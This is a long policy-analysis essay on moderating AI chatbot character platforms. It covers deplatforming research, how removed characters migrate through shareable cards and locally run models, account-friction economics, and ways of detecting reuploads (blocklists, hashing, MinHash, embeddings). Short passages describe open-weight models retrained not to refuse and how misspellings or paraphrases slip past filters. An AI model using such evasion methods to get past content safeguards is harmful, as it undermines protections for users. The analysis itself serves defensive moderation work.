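The same study scored posts with Perspective, a Google program that rates the toxicity of text, and counted those above 0.8 out of 1 as toxic. It looked at posts that mentioned one of the community's fixations, such as "democrats" or "leftists". On thedonald.win, the toxic share of these posts jumped from about 2% to about 3%, then gradually fell, reversing most of the increase by day 120. Among the members matched by username, the toxic share rose by about a third and didn't significantly decline, although this figure includes only members with a toxic post both before and after the move. The incels' toxicity didn't change significantly.

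On the fitted line, the share of posts that were toxic averaged about a quarter higher on thedonald.win than before the move, while the total number of posts was only 10% lower. The community may therefore have written a slightly larger number of toxic posts after leaving Reddit. But exposure also depends on how many people read them, which the study didn't measure. The readership was probably smaller, since half as many people were posting and fewer newcomers were arriving.

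Ali and colleagues (2021) studied individual users who had moved to Gab, a social network with looser rules, after Twitter or Reddit suspended them. According to Binghamton University, where two of the researchers worked, the team developed a method for identifying accounts on different platforms that belong to the same person. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (2023) summarises the result as more activity and more toxic content on Gab. Ali and colleagues also found that these users' potential audience was smaller there.

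But everyone in that sample had moved to Gab, so it leaves out people who gave up after a suspension, who may be the majority. This makes the study poor evidence about the average effect of a ban, though it is good evidence about what committed users do after one.

Later work has mostly found the same combination. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* studied Gettr, another alternative to Twitter, and compared users Twitter had banned with similar users it hadn't banned. According to an earlier version of the paper, the two groups differed only in how active they were on Gettr and whether they kept using it. A ban seems to make people rely more on the alternative without noticeably changing them in other ways. However, the comparison covers only verified users, and most people who move aren't verified.

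*Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023) tracked members of two forums that Reddit banned, r/GreatAwakening, which was devoted to the QAnon conspiracy theory, and r/fatpeoplehate, as they moved to Voat, a copy of Reddit with almost no moderation. Members generally posted less on Voat in the six months after the ban than they had on Reddit in the six months before, but more of what they posted was toxic. The QAnon followers were much more likely than the r/fatpeoplehate members to leave Reddit altogether, so commitment to the subject probably affects how much of a community moves.

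A takedown can reduce total harm even if the smaller audience that remains sees worse material. If a share m of the conversations moves and each becomes k times as harmful, total harm falls as long as m × k is below 1. In the first section's example, 500 of Dr. Holt's 10,000 monthly conversations moved to JanitorAI, and those 500 would have to be 20 times as harmful as before to cancel the benefit. In Wei and colleagues' test, the least safe platform gave unsafe answers about twice as often as the safest, so by that measure about half the conversations would have to move before a takedown increased total harm.

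That calculation treats all unsafe answers and all users alike. Someone who follows a killer character to a third website is probably not typical, and one detailed answer about weapons can do more harm than a thousand rude ones. For characters like that, the harm involving the few users who follow may outweigh the harm prevented by losing the rest of the audience.

### When a whole platform disappeared

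*Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used data from two panels covering 112,705 Americans. The panels were run by Nielsen, which pays people to let it track what they do on their computers and phones. This let the study include people who only read, who are missed when researchers count posts, and follow users to more than one website.

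Parler, a social network popular with the far right, had about 2.3 million daily users when Amazon stopped hosting it on 11 January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol. It came back on 25 February. Researchers compared panel members who had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020 with similar people who had used other fringe sites instead, 996 people in all. This difference-in-differences comparison removes the effect of the political turmoil only if the turmoil affected both groups equally.

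On a given day, Parler's users became 7.4 percentage points less likely to visit Parler on a computer and 17.6 points less likely on a phone. They became more likely to visit other fringe sites, such as Gab and Rumble, by 10.9 points on a computer and 15.9 points on a phone. Their overall chance of visiting any fringe site didn't change significantly, so displacement appears complete in the study's data.

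This is the strongest evidence for the whack-a-mole view, because it includes reading and covers 11 platforms. But it measures only whether people visited on a given day, not how long they stayed or what they read. The two panels included 344 Parler users, so the study could have missed a modest fall. The political moment was extraordinary, and the researchers warn that bans on individuals or groups may work differently.

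Banning individuals seems to work better. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) examined 165 bans of 101 influencers. A year later, Google searches for the influencers were an estimated 63% lower than they would have been without the bans, and visits to their Wikipedia pages were 43% lower. Searches and page views reflect attention from across the internet, including from people who followed an influencer to another platform.

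The difference may lie in what the audience wanted. Parler's users could find the same politics on Gab within minutes, while an influencer's followers had no copy of that person to move to. A character modelled on Adam Lanza falls between these cases because its users may want Lanza in particular, but any copy of the character will satisfy them.

Demand can also shift to whatever the platform left up. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025) covers the period when Twitter suspended accounts after five violations of its pandemic misinformation rules. The odds that content came from right-wing influencers were 3.6 times as high in that period, and tweets from right-wing commentators spread 88% more. News events could explain part of these increases, but a similar shift may occur when a platform deletes three Lanza characters and leaves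 two.

The alternative services also change. Buntain and colleagues (2023) found a sustained rise in engagement with Gab after the bans of January 2021. Parler, by contrast, tightened its rules, and *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) found that toxicity on the site then fell on every measure, even among existing users. Some people may have moved to Gab or Telegram, and those who stayed shared more links to questionable sources. Still, a rival with loose rules today may have stricter ones next year, especially if it depends on an app store or a payment company.

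### How a character moves

An author who wants to move a character has three kinds of place to take it.

The simplest move is to another character platform. JanitorAI, unlike Character.AI, allows sexual content, and many smaller services advertise chats without filters. The character's creator fills in a new form with much the same fields. The new platform's model then plays the character, so the same text may produce worse replies than before. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reports that banned users are turning to uncensored apps, which suggests that such moves happen, but nobody has published figures for how many users follow a particular character.

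Characters can also move as files. Hobbyists share them in a common format called a character card, usually a picture of the character with its definition stored in the image file's metadata. Version 2 of the format has fields for the name, description, personality, scenario, first message, sample dialogue, alternative greetings and instructions to the model. It can also include a "character book" of background facts that the software adds to the prompt when certain words come up. Anyone who shares the image file with its metadata intact shares the whole character. Websites such as Chub offer thousands of cards for download, and several services and programs can open them.

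Takedowns are less effective when a character can be downloaded as a portable file, called a card. The card contains the whole character, so anyone who has downloaded it can upload it again, though users still have to find the new copy. By contrast, a stranger rebuilding a deleted Character.AI character may have only its greeting to work from.

The third option is for users to run the character on their own computer. SillyTavern, a free program that opens character cards, lets the user choose which model writes the replies, either one from an online service or an open-weight model, which anyone can download. A model with 12 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training), stored at half a byte each, takes up about 6 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary gaming graphics card. Hobbyists also distribute versions of open-weight models retrained not to refuse requests.

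When only the user can see a chat, no platform can moderate it, and nobody else can filter a reply or report or delete the character. A website can remove a character's card, but not the copies people have already saved.

Running a model at home takes some skill and suitable hardware, and many Character.AI users talk to characters on a phone. Authors also lose their audience, because a character on someone's laptop doesn't appear in other people's search results. The people who switch to running their own models are therefore probably few and determined, much like the members who followed r/Incels to its own website. A takedown may protect a teenager who would have come across a killer character while browsing without stopping an adult who is looking for one.

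### The image models that left Civitai

The closest documented parallel involves image generators. Civitai is a website where users share add-ons for these programs, including small models trained to draw one real person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people. Most were on Civitai, and nearly all depicted women. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times.

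In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from its payment processors. That July, Emanuel Maiberg reported in 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* that users had reposted more than 5,000 of these models on Hugging Face, one of the main sites for sharing AI models. Volunteers organising on Discord began saving files when Civitai signalled that its rules would change, and sped up after it announced the ban.

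This case includes confirmed reuploads, unlike any of the character cases in the news. A large, respectable website accepted the volunteers' copies of the files, which worked exactly as the originals had.

About one banned model in seven seems to have reappeared there within two months, based on the 5,000 copies and the earlier count of 35,000. This estimate is rough because the two counts used different methods and other copies may exist elsewhere. It also measures the number of files rather than how much people used them. The copies could account for much more than a seventh of the original demand if the volunteers saved the most popular models first, or much less if few people outside the Discord group knew where to look.

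People have less reason to save a character before it disappears than to save one of these models, because a model of a real person takes photographs and computing time to make, while anyone can retype Dr. Holt's greeting from memory. Civitai's users also had warning, whereas most of the character removals in the news came without any, which gave fans no time to organise an archive. A platform that wants to limit copying therefore has a reason not to announce removals in advance, though this is hard on authors whose harmless characters it deletes by mistake.

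### Character.AI's bankruptcy

For a few weeks in 2026, it seemed that Character.AI might close and so provide the missing test. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). *An Update on Character.ai* warned users that the platform would shut down unless a buyer wanted to keep it running. A closure would have removed every character at once, as Amazon's decision removed all of Parler, and researchers could have tracked where the users went.

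The Character.AI shutdown would have been an imperfect test of moderation because the reasons for it were financial. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, describes heavy legal costs and a business that the company admitted was unsustainable even without them. The shutdown would have removed travel planners and mafia romances along with the killers and false therapists, and users would have had weeks to save their favourites. Users left with no characters to talk to might also have moved to other services in far greater numbers than users who had lost only one.

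The closure now looks unlikely. If the sale to Smirks and Pangs falls through, Immersive Holdings can buy the platform, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. Existing adult users are to keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. Disney is paying $20 million for a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property and for certain legal claims, but isn't taking over the platform. As of 5 December, the sale isn't final. The bankruptcy court will hold a hearing on 7 and 8 December, and Character.ai expects to complete the sale around the end of the month.

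Users under 18 will lose their accounts because the sale excludes them. *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026) reports that more than 2.1 million of the more than 21 million US accounts are registered to minors. Those users had already lost open-ended chat, so many of them probably left long ago. Minors who registered with an adult's birth date will presumably be transferred with everyone else. The announcement doesn't explain what will happen to public characters that minors wrote.

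There is no published evidence of where Character.AI's users have gone, before or since the filing, but they do seem to have been leaving. The chief executive's court declaration, as reported by Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, gives about 12 million monthly users, compared with more than 20 million in late 2024. If both figures count users in the same way, the platform lost about 40% of them in under two years. In that time it shut minors out of open-ended chat, added advertising and tightened its filters, so the loss can't be attributed to any one change.

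The limited evidence comes from complaints. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* lists five Reddit forums, with names such as CharacterAIRevolution, whose members were looking for alternatives or protesting against changes to the app. Forums like these help people find a rival, as Discord did for the incels. But one popular post, titled "I’m no longer addicted, I guess", suggests that some users may stop instead of moving. Finding out how many of the missing 8 million are talking to characters elsewhere would require data that follow the same people from one app to the next, as the Parler study did.

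## Making new accounts and new characters costlier

After removing a character, Character.AI can decide how hard it is for the author to publish on its site again, but it can't stop the author from posting the character on JanitorAI.

### Why free accounts weaken every penalty

A penalty on an account can't hurt its owner more than replacing the account would. If opening a new account takes two minutes, a user banned for life loses two minutes, plus whatever they had built up on the old account, such as followers and chat histories.

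*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a community whose members can change usernames whenever they like. In each round, players meet a random partner and choose to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, both get nothing. After each round, a share α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up what a username has done, but a player who changes usernames looks exactly like a newcomer.

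Cooperation is easy to sustain when usernames are permanent. Players cheat anyone who misbehaved in the previous round, so a player who cheats gains 1 point and then loses 2. This fails when new usernames are free, because a cheater can take the extra point, change names and be treated as a newcomer.

A community can protect itself by treating newcomers worse at first. Established members sometimes cheat newcomers, who put up with it. On eBay, for example, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but send goods to a known buyer at once.

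The dues have to outweigh the 1 point that a cheat gains. A cheat who comes back under a new name is still playing in the next round with probability 1 − α. Meeting an established player who collects dues costs the cheat 2 points (−1 instead of 1). Meeting another newcomer costs 1 point, because under the old name the cheat could have collected dues too. If established players collect dues with probability q, cheating doesn't pay when:

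(1 − α) × q × [2(1 − α) + α] ≥ 1

If players stay for ten rounds on average (α = 0.1), q must be at least 58%. The average score then falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95. That 5% loss comes from mistreating innocent newcomers, since the dues deter cheats from coming back.

Friedman and Resnick proved that no other convention does noticeably better in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes. If players all agreed to stop cooperating forever once anyone cheated, that would deter cheating without any dues, but one mistake or one vandal would end cooperation for everyone.

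An entry fee could replace the dues, but it affects rich and poor players differently. Suppose wealthy players mind losing money only a hundredth as much as poor players do. With α = 0.1, a fee F deters a wealthy cheat only if 0.9 × 0.01 × F is more than 1, so F must exceed 111 points. Poor players would never join at that price, because their whole stay is worth only 10 points.

Friedman and Resnick's preferred remedy is to offer each person one pseudonym that they can never replace. People could still use ordinary accounts, but others would distrust those accounts. An intermediary checks that nobody gets two pseudonyms, without learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. In practice this would be done with encryption software, but the procedure can be explained with a paper envelope. The applicant writes a pseudonym on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs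 the outside. The intermediary checks the signature, confirms that this person hasn't applied before, and signs the envelope too. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter, which the applicant can then show to the community.

On a character platform, the company rather than other users punishes rule-breakers. But it has the same problem as the players in the model, because it can't easily tell a returning author from a new one.

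### When an author comes back

An author has a reason to repost a character when the value they expect to get from the copy exceeds the cost of posting it. If v is what a day of the character's life is worth to the author, L is the number of days they expect it to last, and c is the cost of reposting, the author comes back when:

v × L > c

Suppose the user who created the chatbot character Dr. Maren Holt gets 50 cents' worth of enjoyment from each day the character is online. If moderators take 30 days to find a reposted copy, that copy is worth $15 to the user. The table shows how quickly moderators would have to remove a copy to make reposting pointless. All the costs are invented.

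| What the author has to do | Cost to the author | Moderators must remove the copy within |
|---|---|---|
| Paste the text into the same account | $0.10 | 5 hours |
| Open a free new account after a ban | $1 | 2 days |
| Open a new account that needs a phone number | $3 | 6 days |
| Do that and wait a month to publish | $15 | 30 days |

Doubling the effort or expense of reposting therefore deters authors as much as halving the time a copy stays up. A platform can make up for slow moderation by making accounts harder to create, or leave accounts easy to create if its moderators are fast. But if an author reposts anyway, faster removal still reduces exposure, while the added effort or expense has no further effect. Making accounts harder to create also burdens every new author, including those who have never broken a rule.

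Few authors make this calculation, and some will return however hard reposting becomes. Someone who enjoys provoking moderators may even welcome the removals. The condition is more useful for showing what happens when a platform deletes a character but leaves the account alone. Reposting then takes almost no effort, so only very fast removal can deter anyone. The owner of the account that held 24 killer characters in 2026 could have replaced any of them in a minute.

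A Twitter experiment fits this prediction. In *The Economics of Content Moderation*, Jiménez-Durán (2021) reported randomly chosen hateful posts, which made Twitter more likely to remove them. The users who wrote them were no less active afterwards and no less likely to post hate again. But reporting a post didn't guarantee its removal, so the experiment could have missed a small deterrent effect.

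Making new accounts harder to create doesn't help either if authors can keep using their old ones, so a platform has to penalise the existing account first.

### Kinds of friction

*Identity friction* is any requirement to spend money or time, or to disclose one's identity, to get a new account or the right to publish. Some requirements apply when a person opens an account, others only when they publish a character.

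| Friction | Whom it stops | Whom it burdens |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | Almost nobody, since addresses are free | Almost nobody |
| Phone number | People who won't bother to get a second number | People who share a phone or don't want to give their number |
| Payment | Casual returners, and people who don't want to leave a payment record | Poor people, minors and people without a bank card |
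| Identity document | Most banned users, if the platform checks for duplicates | People without documents, and people who need anonymity |
| Waiting period before publishing | Authors who act on impulse | Every new author |
| Limit on new characters | People who post in bulk or rebuild a deleted collection | Prolific authors |
| Loss of publishing rights after repeated violations | Known repeat offenders, until they open another account | Authors whom moderators penalised by mistake |

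Phone checks are weaker than they look because businesses sell verified numbers in bulk. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, verifying one fake account cost an average of $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain in the year to July 2025. In Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers face photo ID rules, it cost $4.93. An earlier study, *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, examined 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts bought from criminals and found that the sellers had avoided the cost of phone numbers by abusing free internet calling services.

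These prices matter most for spammers, who need thousands of accounts. Someone who wants to repost one character needs only one account and may not know that such a market exists. A phone check could therefore stop many casual evaders, even where a professional can get past it for ten cents.

A refundable deposit would be fairer than a fee, because authors who follow the rules would get it back. Friedman and Resnick preferred fees partly because deposits need a central authority to decide who has misbehaved, but a character platform already has one. A deposit would still shut out people who can't spare the money, and if the company keeps forfeited deposits, it has a reason to find violations.

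Waiting periods and limits on new characters require no personal information, and people who only chat would not be affected by them. The typical evader in the Wikipedia study came back after about five days, so a seven-day wait starting when the new account opens would more than double that delay. A limit of three new public characters a day would hardly affect most authors, but the owner of 24 killer characters would need eight days to rebuild the collection.

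Taking away an author's publishing rights has an advantage over closing the account, because the author keeps their own chats and still has something to lose if they evade the penalty.

### The wikis that began to require accounts

Extra steps also stop people who would have done no harm. Hill and Shaw (2020), in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, measured this on 136 wikis, websites written by their readers, hosted by Wikia (now Fandom). Most covered subjects such as games and television series. Anyone could edit them without an account until their administrators began requiring one.

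Hill and Shaw compared the eight weeks before each change with the eight weeks after it, allowing each wiki its own trend. They counted an edit as bad if someone later undid it completely. They estimated that after the change there were 77% fewer bad edits than there would otherwise have been (a coefficient of −1.477 on a natural-log scale), and 34% fewer edits that nobody undid (−0.412).

Administrators might be pleased with those percentages, but there were far more good edits to lose. On a typical wiki, bad edits fell from 44 a week to 10, while good ones fell from 617 to 409. The requirement therefore prevented 34 bad edits and 208 good ones, about six good edits for each bad one. (The paper's figure of seven includes the bad edit itself.)

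People who already had accounts also made 37% fewer good edits, although nothing had changed for them. Hill and Shaw think that unregistered visitors' contributions, even poor ones, had been giving regular editors something to improve.

The administrators chose when to make the change, and some may have done so during a wave of vandalism that would have passed anyway. Hill and Shaw found no sign that this biased their results, but they couldn't rule it out, and they had no comparison group of similar wikis. The effects also varied, with good edits rising on 50 of the wikis.

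The trade-off could be even worse with characters if few of them are harmful. Suppose one new character in 100 is harmful, and a new check deters people from making 77% of the harmful characters and 34% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 characters, the platform would lose 77 harmful ones and 3,366 harmless ones, or about 44 harmless characters for each harmful one.

That is less alarming for chatbot characters, for two reasons. Most characters get little use, so many of the lost ones would hardly have been missed. And a bad edit does little damage before someone undoes it, while one conversation with a character that plays a killer might help someone plan an attack. Hill and Shaw accept that a requirement could be worthwhile if each bad act were extremely damaging. This is a reason to make risky characters, such as those that claim to be doctors or use a real person's photograph, harder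 to create without adding obstacles for travel planners.

### Whether verification reduces repeat abuse

The wiki study counted bad edits but didn't track whether the same people had made them before. There is much less evidence on repeat offenders. When the live-streaming site Twitch introduced phone verification for chat, it promised to monitor the effect and said it would soon add a separate tool against ban evasion (Twitch, 2021). It evidently didn't expect phone verification alone to solve the problem.

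The most relevant figures come from Tinder, which now makes new users in several countries take a video selfie. *First-of-Its-Kind Face Check Technology Helps Confirm Users Are Real* (2025), from Tinder's owner Match Group, explains that the software confirms the person is real, compares their face with their profile photos and looks for the same face on other accounts. Match Group reported that users' exposure to "potential bad actors" fell by more than 60% and reports of them by more than 40%.

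This measures exposure, since it comes from a random sample of the profiles users viewed. But Match Group credits the fall to the face check together with other safety measures. A later results announcement, Match Group's *Tinder Sparks Coverage, a Core Engagement Metric for Conversations, Increased 4% Y/Y*, attributes a drop of more than 50% in interactions with bad actors to the face check and reports little effect on revenue. Neither announcement describes a control group.

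Tinder's bad actors also include bots and scammers. A bot fails a face check whether or not Tinder has banned its owner before, so the figures don't show how many banned people the check kept out. They suggest that a strict check can remove a lot of abuse without driving away paying customers. But Tinder's users already expect to show their faces, and someone who writes mafia romances under a pseudonym may not be willing to.

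### Character.AI's age restriction

Character.AI's largest experiment with identity checks was its ban on open-ended chat for under-18s. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reported that before the ban took effect in November 2025, the company limited minors to two hours a day and lowered the limit over the following weeks. It also introduced an "age-assurance" system to sort users into age groups. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families suing the company, called this a good first step but said the company hadn't explained how it would verify ages or protect privacy.

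The Kentucky attorney general alleges that minors can get round the restriction, but nobody has published a count of how many do. The number of accounts registered to minors leaves them out, because they claim to be adults.

The restriction affected many of the platform's most enthusiastic users, including the teenagers who made up half of its Discord community. Blake and colleagues found that 59% of the people they studied there made their own characters, so some of these teenagers had probably created characters that other people enjoyed.

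In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a paper from a technology-policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) calls age verification an ineffective idea borrowed from social media and recommends parental controls and targeted safeguards instead. But Meta, Google, TikTok and Roblox are among the companies increasing their efforts to identify which users are children, according to ABC News' *Social media companies are trying harder to know which users are kids* (2026).

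Even a perfect age check wouldn't stop banned adult authors from opening new accounts, because it establishes only that they are over 18. To keep them out, a platform has to recognise them as people it has already banned, which requires much more sensitive information.

### Privacy and anonymity

Many harmless authors have good reasons to hide who they are. *Who is harmed by a "Real Names" policy*, a list compiled by opponents of such rules, gives harassment, lost jobs and, in some countries, arrest as possible harms. Character authors face these risks too, as many of them write about sex and relationships. A teacher who writes erotic characters could lose their job if the platform leaked its identity records, and someone who writes gay romance could be prosecuted in some countries.

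Users also can't be sure who will hold their information later. In *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, a newsletter article about the Character.AI bankruptcy, Brinsa points out that the lead bidder's deal depended on a court order allowing users' chats to be transferred without asking the users again. If Character.AI had collected passports from every author, a bankruptcy court might now be deciding what to do with those too.

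Friedman and Resnick's sealed envelope partly addresses this objection. To enforce a ban, a platform needs to know whether an applicant has had an account before, but not the applicant's name. Tinder's method is less private. Tinder deletes the video but keeps an encrypted map of each user's face to detect duplicate accounts, so users must trust the company that bans them to protect it.

Even with the envelope, the intermediary has to check real identities, which excludes people without documents, and a determined evader could use a relative's. The intermediary might also guess who owns new pseudonyms by watching when they appear, unless people wait a while before using theirs.

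Mistakes would also become more serious, because a wrongly banned author could never start again. In Friedman and Resnick's model with permanent names, players punish a cheat for only one round, which is enough to keep almost everyone honest. A platform that gave each author a single permanent pseudonym could likewise suspend an author's publishing rights for a few months instead of imposing a lifetime ban, and allow appeals.

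A platform could also ask for the pseudonym only when someone wants to publish to strangers. Anyone could then chat or write private characters without proving anything. A platform that doesn't want to build such a system can still penalise existing accounts and make new authors wait before publishing, without learning anyone's name.

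## Recognising a removed character when it is uploaded again

A platform that recognises a reuploaded character can refuse it before anyone talks to it, without knowing who the author is. The platform keeps a record of each character it removes and compares new characters with those records. Comparison methods differ in how much an author can change a character before the platform no longer recognises it.

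### Name blocklists

A blocklist rejects any new character whose text contains a listed word or name. This stops everyone who uses a listed name, including people who never saw the removed character, but it misses any spelling that isn't on the list.

After Character.AI removed the Warner characters, TechRadar's *Why your favorite fictional AI friends are vanishing from Character.AI* reported that "Harold Putter" and "Dany Dragonlady" still worked. Futurism's Harrison Dupré found that most "Ronald Weasley" characters had gone but most "Ron Weasley" ones hadn't, although fans usually call him Ron. Harrison Dupré also noted that "Joker" characters were still plentiful, perhaps because "joker" is an ordinary word.

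A platform can generate likely variants of a removed character's name instead of waiting for authors to invent them. *LLM App Squatting and Cloning* (Xie, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that alters names in 14 ways, such as adding a word, dropping punctuation or changing the word order. The tool produced 14,520 variants of the names of ten popular chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store, which offers custom versions of ChatGPT, and 206 chatbots in the store used one of them. An older tool designed for phone apps had found only 28. Adding a word, as in "Husband Snape", accounted for 114 of the 206.

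But 106 of the 206 resembled the name of one chatbot, "Python". Python is also a programming language, so many of those authors probably weren't copying anyone. A list of spelling variants would also miss "the boy who lived", which refers to Harry Potter without using his name.

Kieserman and colleagues confirmed that Character.AI's keyword filter refuses some slurs and profanity in new characters. They concluded from the "pedophile" character that the company enforces the filter inconsistently. But one character isn't enough to tell what went wrong, because the word may not have been on the list or the character may have been older than the filter.

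### Exact hashes

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. The platform stores the codes of removed characters and looks up the code of each new character, which takes almost no time however long the list is.

Suppose the platform has removed this gardening character. It is harmless, but only the wording matters here.

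- **Original:** Rosa is a retired gardener who gives patient advice about growing tomatoes in small pots.
- **Edited copy:** Rosie is a retired gardener who gives friendly advice about growing tomatoes in small pots.

The author has changed two words out of 15, so the codes have nothing in common and the copy gets through.

Hashing each field separately helps. Dr. Maren Holt's author renamed the character "Dr. M. Holt" but kept her greeting, so a hash of the greeting alone would have caught the reupload. The platform would have to ignore very short fields, because thousands of authors write "Hi, how are you?" without copying anyone. When Xie and colleagues looked for edited copies, they skipped texts under 50 letters and spaces. Dr. Holt's greeting has 55, so it would be long enough to check under that limit.

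### Word overlap

*Jaccard similarity* measures how much two sets overlap:

J = items in both sets / items in either set

For text, the items are usually short runs of words or letters. The original gardener text and its copy each contain 14 pairs of neighbouring words ("Rosa is", "is a", "a retired" and so on). The edits replace three of the original pairs, "Rosa is", "gives patient" and "patient advice", with three new ones. The texts therefore share 11 pairs and each has three of its own, so J = 11 / (11 + 3 + 3) = 0.65.

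A common threshold for calling two texts near-duplicates is a Jaccard similarity (J) of 0.8, so the copy would still get through. Two edits lower J this much because the text is so short. The same edits to a 500-word definition would leave J at about 0.99, but few characters have a definition that long.

Xie and colleagues measured similarity differently, by counting the single-letter changes needed to turn one text into the other and dividing by the length of the longer text. Rosa's copy needs 8 changes in 91 letters and spaces, so it is 91% similar. Their threshold was 95%, so they would have missed it too.

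Comparing every new character with every removed one would also be slow. With a million removed characters and 300,000 new ones a day, the platform would need 300 billion comparisons daily. A technique called MinHash avoids most of them. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which describes how to clear duplicates out of training data for language models, uses a typical version:

1. Split each text into overlapping runs of five letters.
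2. Use a hash function to give each run a random-looking number, and keep only the smallest. Do this with 112 different functions, so that 112 numbers stand for the text.
3. Divide the 112 numbers into 14 bands of eight. Compare two texts only if all eight numbers agree in at least one band.
4. Count the pair as near-duplicates if their estimated similarity is above 0.8.

The second step works because every run found in either text is equally likely to get the smallest number. The two texts agree on that number only if they share the run, so the chance that they agree is J. The chance that a pair passes the third step is therefore:

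1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴

*RefinedGAW* (2026), which used the same bands on runs of words, gives this chance as 92% when J is 0.8 and 5% when J is 0.5. For the gardener, where J is 0.65, the chance is about 35%, and the fourth step would reject the pair even if the bands matched it.

Checking for word overlap catches light edits to longer texts but misses paraphrases. In a test on 200 passages, *HaloMark* (2026) reports an average overlap score (J) of 0.86 after edits to up to a tenth of the text, but only 0.30 for paraphrases. An author who asks a chatbot to reword a character's greeting will usually avoid detection.

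### Text embeddings

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that reflects a text's meaning, like those that Niverthi and colleagues used to compare accounts. Two texts can have similar lists even if they share no words. To compare two lists, a and b, software calculates their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction:

similarity = a · b / (|a| |b|)

Suppose Rosa's author submits a paraphrase: "Rosie spent her life tending gardens and will happily help you raise tomatoes on a balcony." Someone else, who has never heard of Rosa, writes: "Walt is a friendly farmer who teaches beginners to grow tomatoes on a balcony."

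| New character | Exact hash | J (word pairs) | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy | Match | 1 | Identical |
| Two words changed | No match | 0.65 | Very close |
| Paraphrase | No match | 0 | Probably close |
| The stranger's farmer | No match | 0.04 | Probably close |

The embedding would probably catch both the paraphrase and Walt. It can show that two characters are alike, but not that one came from the other. Catching Walt is useful if the platform removed the original because of its subject, but a false alarm if it removed the original for copying someone's text.

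The type of embedding matters. In a test on old newspaper articles, *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) scored a general-purpose embedding at 70 and one trained to find duplicates at 91.5, where 100 is a perfect grouping of the articles.

Misspellings are another weakness of both word overlap and ordinary embeddings. Spammers exploit this by adding typos, invisible symbols and random words. *RETSim* (Zhang, Vallis and colleagues, 2023) describes a small embedding model that Google trained on deliberately garbled text. The researchers altered up to a quarter of the words, letters and sentences in 10,000 English texts. RETSim ranked the right original first 99% of the time, compared with 59% for MinHash.

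That comparison overstates RETSim's advantage, because the researchers gave MinHash only 10 hash functions. With 256, on scholarly abstracts that nobody had deliberately garbled, MinHash was 91.8% accurate and RETSim at most 92.8%. But MinHash did poorly on short texts, and the text of most characters is short. Speed isn't a serious obstacle either. RETSim handled 270 Wikipedia articles a second on an ordinary processor, so it could process 300,000 new characters in under 20 minutes.

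### How much copying there is

Xie and colleagues looked for copies among 785,129 chatbots in six stores, including 7,048 Character.AI characters. Only 20 of the Character.AI characters had instructions identical to another chatbot's. Among those with enough text to compare, the letter-change method flagged 13 of 1,674 (0.8%) and an embedding flagged 50 of 937 (5.3%). The embedding figure is higher partly because only it includes identical texts.

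These are copies of live chatbots, not removed ones, and most were harmless. The researchers inspected 370 by hand and found that 4.9% broke a store's rules. A platform should therefore compare new characters with those it has removed for a serious reason, rather than treat every resemblance as an offence.

The study also has some evidence on how much people use copies. Two chatbots with nearly identical instructions, from different creators, had 13 million and 4.2 million conversations. That is unusual, since 82% of the chatbots flagged as copies had no more than 1,000. The flagged group includes the originals, so typical copies may have been used even less. None of this evidence involved a takedown, and a copy competing with its original may attract less use than one that replaces it.

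### Avatars and the Christchurch video

A *perceptual hash* is a code computed from a picture in such a way that small changes to the picture change the code only slightly. One common kind shrinks the picture to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down, and records whether each square is brighter than the one to its right. That gives 64 yes-or-no answers, and two pictures match if nearly all their answers are the same. Resizing a picture changes few of the answers, but mirroring or heavily cropping it changes many.

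Matching images would work well for characters that impersonate real people, because their creators tend to reuse the same few photographs. The Setzer characters, for example, used Setzer's picture. It would do little against false therapists, since a character like Dr. Holt can have any face. It would also flag harmless fan fiction characters, thousands of which may share one film still.

The best-known test of this approach involved video. In March 2019, a gunman who killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, livestreamed the attack on Facebook. Facebook removed the video and hashed it. Rosen (2019) reports in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* that the company blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload in the first 24 hours and removed about 300,000 more after people had posted them. It therefore blocked about 80% of the copies it found that day before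 anyone could watch them. People had viewed the original only about 4,000 times before its removal, so most of the potential views would have come from copies.

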